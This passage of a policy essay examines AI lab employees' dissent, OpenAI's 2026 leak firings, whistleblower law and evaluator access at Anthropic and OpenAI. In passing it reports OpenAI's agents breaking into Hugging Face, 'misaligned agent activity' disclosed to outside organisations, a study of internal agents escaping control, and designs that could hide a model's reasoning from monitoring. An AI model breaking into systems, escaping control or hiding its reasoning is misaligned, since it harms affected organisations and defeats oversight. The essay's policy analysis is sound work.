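Some people still withheld their names. The copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Anonymous | Share anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
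| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |

The last column is not a reliable measure of fear. Almost a quarter of Anthropic's signatories hid their names on a letter that their own chief executive had signed, perhaps to avoid online abuse or trouble with a future employer or the immigration authorities. OpenAI, which had the most public history of firing people over alleged leaks, had one of the lowest shares of anonymous signatories. But the figures cover only people who signed, and the most frightened employees may not have trusted the website to keep them anonymous.

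The comments are better evidence of open dissent than the signatures. In the copy that akrolsmir saved, 70 signatories had added comments, and some went well beyond anything the companies had endorsed. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned models at OpenAI, wrote under his own name that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even "an indefinite ban on AI development".

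All of this happened about two months before OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all signed by name. The petition shows that many employees felt free to discuss AI policy in July, but not whether they felt equally free in October or would have told an outsider about a failed safety test.

### Other open dissent in 2026

Some employees opposed their own executives more directly. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven people working at OpenAI gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a political fund that supports candidates who favour stricter safety rules. Its founders created it partly to counter a network backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. US law requires such funds to disclose their donors, so the seven could expect the company to find out. They had some legal protection, because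 California forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities.

OpenAI staff told Curi they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. A company spokesperson said there was a lot of internal debate and called it a good thing.

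Part of this story became public through a leak. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal Slack messages about the company's politics. The news site Semafor published the article on 2 October, the day after the press first reported the firings. The source may have handed over the messages weeks earlier, before the firings could have deterred them. But OpenAI's leak investigations were already known by then, and they did not stop the source.

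Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several safety researchers responsible for safeguards at leading labs resigned publicly in one week in February 2026. According to the radio station KFGO, one OpenAI researcher left after two years and explained why in The New York Times. She had "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could be used to manipulate people.

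Resignations are hard to use as evidence of whether the threat of being fired silences employees, because people who have left can't be fired. An employee who quits before criticising her lab may have felt free to speak all along, or may have thought that leaving was the only safe way to speak. Even after leaving, she can be sued if she reveals secrets.

The response to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is more informative. Coxon said that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague who still worked there publicly agreed, and Curi reports that several others endorsed his concerns. These people still had jobs and, very likely, unvested equity to lose, but they were stating opinions about AI in general, which no confidentiality agreement forbids.

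All of this dissent became public before OpenAI's firings or within days of them, so it isn't evidence of how employees reacted to losing three colleagues. The firings may have changed whom employees talk to. Someone who thinks OpenAI dismissed Korbak for talking to METR may decide that an anonymous call to a reporter is safer than a recorded meeting with an evaluator. That would be bad for both the lab and safety, since an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement is much less likely than a reporter to publish technical details.

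### Why silence is hard to measure

Outsiders can count the employees who speak up, but not those who wanted to speak and stayed silent. Suppose 100 lab employees have a serious safety concern one year and 20 of them voice it. The next year, after several accidents, 400 have such a concern and 40 voice it. Public dissent has doubled, but the share of worried employees who speak has fallen from 20% to 10%. Something similar could have happened in 2026, when models became much more capable and the break-in at Hugging Face gave employees more to worry about. Outsiders can't tell whether it did from the number of open letters and resignations.

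Employees may also stay silent because they think their lab is careful, because a manager has already fixed the problem, or because they doubt that a public statement would help. Leak investigations and the threat of dismissal are meant to prevent some disclosures, such as sending model designs to competitors. The threat has a chilling effect only when people also stop saying things they are allowed to say, and this is hard to distinguish from the intended effect when the rules are unclear.

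Fear can affect small decisions that nobody records. A researcher might leave a doubt out of an email, decline a call with an evaluator, or avoid opening a document because the log would show her name. Her colleagues would notice nothing unusual, and she might sincerely say she was just busy.

When employees are asked directly, those who most fear being identified are the least likely to answer honestly. Survey researchers partly solve this with a list experiment. They give half the participants four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have kept a safety concern to myself because I feared for my job." If the first group's average is 1.5 and the second's is 1.8, about 30% of the second group probably agreed with the extra statement, but nobody can tell which people did.

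This method protects individuals well but needs many respondents. With 200 people in each half, the margin of error could easily be 20 percentage points, so if the result were 30%, the true figure might be anywhere from 10% to 50%. A lab with thousands of employees could run such a survey across the whole company, but it could not get a useful answer from a cleared team of 12.

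## Where does legitimate information security end and suppression begin?

A lab is protecting information when it punishes someone for passing on material that would help an attacker or a competitor, under a rule the person knew about. Stealing a model's weights is a clear case. A lab is suppressing dissent when it uses secrecy to keep people from learning about a danger, or forbids criticism that reveals nothing confidential, as a lifelong ban on criticism clearly does. OpenAI's firings of researchers in 2024 and 2026 are harder to classify, mainly because the company has not published what it thinks they leaked.

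Six questions help distinguish legitimate security from suppression: what the employee disclosed, who received it, whether she had tried internal channels, whether the rule was clear and applied to everyone, whether the penalty fitted the disclosure, and who judged the case. Any one of them can mislead on its own.

### Whom disclosure hurts, and whom secrecy hurts

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A leaked attack method can hurt anyone who uses a computer, whereas a leaked training method mainly costs the company money, but keeping information secret can also hurt people.

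| Kind of secret | Who may suffer if it gets out | Who may suffer if it stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The public, if a thief removes the safeguards; the developer | Almost nobody, since a warning doesn't require them |
| Training methods, chips and infrastructure | The developer; perhaps the public, if careless rivals catch up sooner | People who rely on monitoring, if a new design weakens it |
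| Dangerous capabilities | Potential victims, if the details help attackers | Potential victims, who can't prepare |
| Incidents | The developer; other targets, if the security hole is still open | Victims who don't know they should check their systems |
| Plans and governance disputes | The company and its executives | Staff, investors and officials who rely on its safety promises |

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, stole information about the hardware and software that the company's data centres use to train large AI models. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he uploaded more than two thousand pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and later founded his own. He told potential investors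 that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the theft counts, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

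Google suffered most of the direct harm in this case. Some of the chip designs were meant to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on the chipmaker Nvidia. The public could suffer too if stolen technology helped a less careful developer build powerful models sooner, but that harm is indirect and hard to prove. Ding was not warning anyone. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called his theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but Ding still had the files nineteen months after he started. Labs therefore have good reason to watch for insiders who are not skilled spies.

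The 2026 spying case at OpenAI is less settled. On 30 September, the company found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI told the FBI and fired an engineer, who was arrested on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept conversations. They allege in their complaint that he had repeatedly gone near the room without permission to use it, and that a newly installed camera filmed him checking behind the television.

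He has been charged but not convicted, and the complaint doesn't say what he planned to do with any recordings. OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly took weights, source code or customer data. But a hidden recorder in a meeting room could capture arguments about safety along with designs and launch plans. It could also discourage dissent, because employees are less likely to challenge an executive if they think someone outside the room may be listening.

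The recorder can't explain why OpenAI inspected the three researchers' phones, because the company found it about a week after doing so.

With dangerous capabilities, when to disclose matters as well as how much detail to disclose. Suppose a lab's model finds a flaw in the encryption that banks use. Publishing the method at once would let criminals use it before the banks have replaced their systems, but saying nothing would give the banks no reason to hurry. The lab can reduce both risks by giving the method to the few people who can fix the flaw and telling everyone else which systems to replace. However, attackers may start looking for the flaw once they know it exists.

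Keeping an incident secret can hurt the organisations it affected. Nolan reports that in the week of the 2026 firings, OpenAI told more than 100 outside organisations about "misaligned agent activity". Those organisations needed to check their systems, and each week of delay reduced their chance of limiting any damage. For the company, disclosing an incident mostly means embarrassment and possible lawsuits, which are real harms but a poor reason to keep victims uninformed.

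### What did the employee disclose?

A company that punishes someone for a disclosure should be able to tell them, at least in private, which part was harmful. If an employee reveals only that her lab skipped a safety test, a thief learns nothing he can use, but he may learn a great deal if she attaches the training code to show how the model works.

A short remark can be more valuable to a rival than it seems. Suppose a lab spends $10 million on each of five new designs and only one works. An employee who tells a rival which one has disclosed a single fact, but the rival can skip the other four and save up to $40 million. METR ran into a similar difficulty. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that some of the material Anthropic removed was hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information.

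### Who received it?

A test report can be useful or dangerous depending on who reads it. A regulator can order a company to hand over more documents, and an evaluator may have signed a confidentiality agreement, but a competitor has an incentive to exploit what it learns. An employee who posts something publicly can't control who reads it.

But trustworthy people can also lose secrets, and every organisation that receives a lab's secrets is one more target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had targeted it twice that spring. In March they stole a key that gave paid access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more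 on security.

Employees sometimes also have a good reason to talk to competitors. Mikita Balesni was trying to get several companies to promise not to make their models harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues say this work can succeed only through "extensive communication with external parties". Negotiating a limit on certain model designs is difficult without discussing designs. Such a case should be judged by what Balesni's managers had approved.

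### Did the employee try inside routes, and did they work?

Raising a concern inside a company lets colleagues fix the problem without exposing secrets, and lets managers correct an employee who has misunderstood something. Someone who goes straight to a newspaper with a technical secret has a weaker case than someone who first told the board.

This test can be unfair to an employee whose internal report would end up with the person she is worried about. In a small team, even an anonymous report may identify her. Employees who expect to be punished for reporting internally can hardly be blamed for not doing it. Leopold Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI gave him a warning for writing to its board, and that the warning later counted against him.

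A good measure of whether an internal reporting route worked is whether somebody with the power to change the decision examined the evidence and gave a reason that addressed it. Getting a reply doesn't necessarily mean it worked. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned about poor monitoring, and executives replied that the tests had to move fast. But an employee can't claim that the process failed just because she dislikes the decision.

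### Was the rule clear, and did the company apply it to everyone?

Uneven enforcement of a confidentiality rule is one of the best signs that a company is punishing something other than the leak. Suppose a lab finds that 20 employees have sent draft documents to outsiders, and that four of them had earlier complained about safety. If it fires three of those four and only one of the other 16, it has dismissed 75% of the people who complained and about 6% of the rest. The four might have sent more sensitive drafts, but the company would need to explain the difference.

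A clear and evenly applied rule can still suppress dissent. OpenAI's old exit agreements explicitly prohibited disparaging the company, and OpenAI asked departing employees in general to sign them, not just its critics.

A company may also leave a rule unclear without meaning to trap anyone. Korbak and colleagues call the Hugging Face investigation unprecedented, and no company can write procedures for every emergency in advance. But it can warn people who misjudge an unsettled rule, and dismiss only those who ignore the warning. OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules more than once, but does not say whether it had warned them after an earlier breach.

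### Did the penalty fit the disclosure?

If a lab dismisses someone over a trivial mistake, other employees may conclude that the mistake was not the real reason. They may also stop having conversations the rules allow, since they can't predict which small error will get them fired. Employees can more easily judge what they risk when a lab reserves its harshest penalties for serious breaches.

A severe penalty doesn't by itself prove a bad motive, though, because leakers are hard to catch. If a leaker expects to gain something worth $20,000 and knows that the company identifies one leaker in ten, the penalty has to cost him more than $200,000 before leaking becomes a bad bet. A security team could reasonably want a penalty that large, even though it greatly exceeds the value of the leak. But innocent people also risk being wrongly punished, so a harsher penalty gives them more reason to stay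 quiet.

Whether an employee's conduct deserved punishment matters more than how severe the penalty was, because even mild penalties can have a large effect. A written warning has no immediate consequences for an employee, but if she gets it for contacting the board, her colleagues may never contact the board themselves.

### Who judged the case?

A lab investigating a leak usually is, or believes it is, the victim. If the leak also criticized the lab's executives, they have a second reason to want someone found guilty. Someone without a stake in the result is more likely to notice when an accusation goes beyond the evidence.

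The jury convicted Ding on all fourteen charges, but the judge found that there was not enough evidence for half of them. A company with similar evidence might have concluded that it had caught a spy, and nobody would have corrected it. No outside review of the evidence is publicly known in either of OpenAI's leak cases.

Outside judges have limits too. Even an impartial arbitrator may work in private, so other employees learn nothing from the decision. A court may be both impartial and public but have to apply a law that doesn't address the most important question. If a lab fired an employee in California purely for telling METR about a danger, a judge could accept her whole account and still rule against her.

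### The tests applied to six cases

The table applies the six questions to two general cases (the theft of weights and a report to a regulator under California law) and to four disputes at OpenAI.

| Case | Disclosed | Recipient | Inside routes | Rule | Penalty | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The whole model | A rival or foreign state | No excuse for theft | Clear | Dismissal, possibly prison | A court |
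| Security memo to the board | Weak defences | Directors | This is one | No published ban | A warning, he says | The company |
| Redacted document sent for comment | Safety ideas, a planning date | Three outside researchers | He wasn't raising an alarm | Disputed | Dismissal | The company |
| Lifelong ban on criticism | Nothing secret | Anyone | No exception for failed reports | Clear | Loss of earned equity | A private arbitrator |
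| Private messages with an evaluator | Unknown | A researcher at a group with some access | They had argued their case inside | Disputed | Dismissal | The company |
| Report to a regulator | A suspected crime | Officials who can investigate | Not required | Set by law | None allowed | A court, if the company retaliates |

An employee who steals a model's weights commits a security breach, even if she does it so that independent experts can prove the model is dangerous. Somebody could steal her copy, and hardly anything she might say in public would justify that risk. She could instead describe what she saw, or ask a regulator to demand a test on the company's own computers.

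Punishing an employee for a memo because it went to the board is suppression, since the board's job is to oversee executives. A company could still require staff to send such memos over a secure system, or discipline someone who uses a memo to insult colleagues. OpenAI's warning to Aschenbrenner would need a reason of that kind to be defensible, and OpenAI has not publicly given one.

The redacted document he sent to outside researchers is a closer case. He had removed some sensitive details, which counts in his favour, but he had decided himself what to remove, and OpenAI was entitled to its own view of what was confidential. If he was wrong about one line, a correction or warning would normally be enough. Dismissal would be easier to justify if OpenAI had fired others for similar mistakes, or if the document contained more than he has described.

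The lifelong ban on criticism does quite well on some of the tests, since OpenAI put it in writing, didn't apply it only to critics, and let an arbitrator settle disputes. But it is still the clearest case of suppression in the table, because the separate confidentiality duty already covered any secrets it protected. Counting how many tests a rule passes is therefore a bad way to judge it.

We can't judge the messages between the three researchers and Ryan Greenblatt without knowing what they contained. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information in the investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A description of how the company connects its computers would be commercially valuable but of little use to a safety evaluator. If the researchers told him that a new design hid part of a model's reasoning, that would be important for safety but would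 still reveal a trade secret. The three deny sharing anything confidential. If that is true, the most OpenAI could fairly complain about is their choice of a private app.

An employee should face no penalty for reporting a suspected crime to a regulator. She should still leave out details that officials don't need, because government offices can also be broken into. The company can still discipline her for something unrelated, so courts look closely at its records and the timing of the discipline.

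### Should the law protect disclosure to outside safety groups?

The 2026 firings started an argument over whether employees should have a legal right to take concerns to groups such as METR. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks they probably shouldn't. He gave no reasons at the time, but his earlier worry about disgruntled employees passing secrets to competitors would also apply here. A related problem is that anyone can set up an organisation and call it a safety evaluator.

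Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, who say they have worked inside a frontier lab and helped AI whistleblowers, take a different view in Fortune, accusing OpenAI of policing its safety staff more strictly than its own conduct. They point out that within about three weeks, OpenAI's chief executive welcomed employee-like access for evaluators, its president signed the White House accord, and the company reportedly fired people for sharing information with an evaluator. They argue that under a voluntary system, a lab "shares only what it wants and hides the rest."

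To support this, they write that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet until outside investigators found it. That is good evidence that the public can't rely on OpenAI to report problems promptly. It is weaker evidence about the firings because, as Nolan notes, nobody has shown that the researchers' alleged disclosures concerned those incidents.

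OpenAI can consistently support outside evaluation while objecting to employees deciding for themselves what to disclose, just as a bank can hire an auditor without letting every cashier email customer records. The drawback for the public is that the company then controls which files the evaluator sees, and an evaluator who doesn't know about a problem can't ask for the right file.

The fired researchers ask for less than Koch's article might suggest. In their letter, they say that safety staff need close contact with outside experts, under rules that OpenAI has set out clearly, not that employees should be free to send secrets to any safety organisation. Someone could agree with them and also with Bullock's view that the law shouldn't protect unauthorised disclosures.

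OpenAI also supports such contact in principle, but says the three broke its procedures, which outsiders can't read.

The main disagreement is over what an employee should do when she thinks her company is hiding a danger from an evaluator it has invited in. Under Bullock's reading of the law, she can take her concern only to managers and government officials. That may be enough if the officials understand AI and can act on a danger when no law has been broken, but at present they often can't. An evaluator has the expertise, but publishing is its only way to make the company act.

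Legislators could protect a narrow class of disclosures, for example only truthful answers to an auditor whom the company has hired and who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Disclosures to competitors or self-appointed groups would not qualify. The protection could also exclude model weights, attack instructions and details unrelated to the assessment. Employees would then have a safe way to correct a misleading presentation by their managers.

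Companies might respond by hiring less inquisitive auditors or keeping staff away from them. A legal duty to admit qualified auditors would reduce that risk, but someone would have to decide who qualifies. The narrow protection still seems better than the current position, in which an employee may have to choose between answering an auditor honestly and keeping her job.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

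METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is a useful example of how a lab can share secrets under controlled conditions. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

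Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. In return, METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

METR still published its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. On one measure that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

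Anthropic also did not prevent METR from disagreeing with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of such a risk. METR had compared the public version of the risk report with a private one, which an outsider could not have done.

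However, readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Another expert might interpret it differently, but can't see it. METR reduced this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are.

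Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how a lab speeds up its research would help competitors do the same. If faster progress is dangerous, keeping those details secret may benefit the public as well as Anthropic. But a company could give this reason for almost any commercial secret, and Anthropic decided for itself when the reason applied. An independent person with access to the full text could have settled disagreements over individual redactions.

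Redactions need not be so extensive. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from noted exceptions, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The subjects were different, though, and evidence about the speed of a company's research is probably more valuable to competitors than evidence about the risk from its agents.

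In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a six-person METR team employee-like access, including company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, which make tests harder for others to repeat. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, pointed out that besides access, evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests.

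OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but said they fell short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, is placing a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

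Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The restriction protects readers from rumours and mistakes. But to ask for confirmation, Apollo may have to tell OpenAI what it heard, and in a small team this could reveal who said it. An employee with a serious concern would be safer pointing Apollo to a record it can cite.

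### Which remedies would help?

Written rules for contact with evaluators are the easiest remedy. A lab could publish them within weeks, and the fired researchers have asked OpenAI to do so. The most useful rule would bar the company from punishing an employee for a disclosure that an authorised person approved in writing. Approval should come quickly, because an evaluator with six days to investigate can't spend most of them waiting for an answer. Keeping these conversations on the lab's own systems would leave a record that protects both sides, though it would discourage anyone who wanted to criticise a manager.

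A rule can be clear and still be far too strict. If a lab let evaluators speak to staff only with a company lawyer present, everyone would understand the rule, but few people would say anything awkward for the lab. Evaluators could guard against this by refusing to work under such terms or by describing them at the top of their reports.

Labs could also name an outside organisation that employees may approach without permission when they think the company is hiding a danger. The "right to warn" signatories asked for something similar. The organisation would need secure systems, technical expertise and no financial interest in the result. Anthropic already says that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they assess. An employee could take a concern to the organisation before deciding whether to contact a journalist, and it could tell her if she had misunderstood the evidence.

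Its main weakness would be that the lab chose it and could replace it, so the lab should commit to the arrangement for several years and explain any early change. Naming one or two recipients would also be safer than naming ten, because attackers have already tried to get into METR's systems.

Independent review would help most after a disputed dismissal. A reviewer with access to the full file could check what the employee disclosed, which rule applied and how the company had treated others who broke it. She could then publish her conclusion without revealing the secret. This might help OpenAI as much as its critics, because the company may have strong evidence against the three researchers that it can't safely make public.

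A review shouldn't delay urgent security measures. A lab that suspects an employee of a serious leak can cut off her access the same day, but keep paying her and postpone the decision on dismissal until the review is finished. This would cost the lab a few weeks' salary if she were guilty, and would avoid losing a researcher and frightening her colleagues if she were innocent. The board should choose the reviewer, since the employee may have criticised the executives, but someone from outside the company would be a more credible reviewer than a director.

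Secure channels to regulators are the best option for the most serious concerns, because officials can demand documents and the law already protects many reports to them. California's attorney general and the EU's AI Office both accept whistleblower reports. A good channel would let an employee begin with a short description without technical secrets. Officials with the right expertise could then ask for specific evidence and store it on protected systems. Officials would then hold fewer secrets, and the employee would not have to guess how much to send.

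Even an excellent reporting channel will disappoint employees if officials can't act on what they learn. Legislators would have to give regulators the power to delay a dangerous model's release even when its developer has broken no law. Until they do, some employees will keep taking their concerns to evaluators and journalists, who can at least tell other people.
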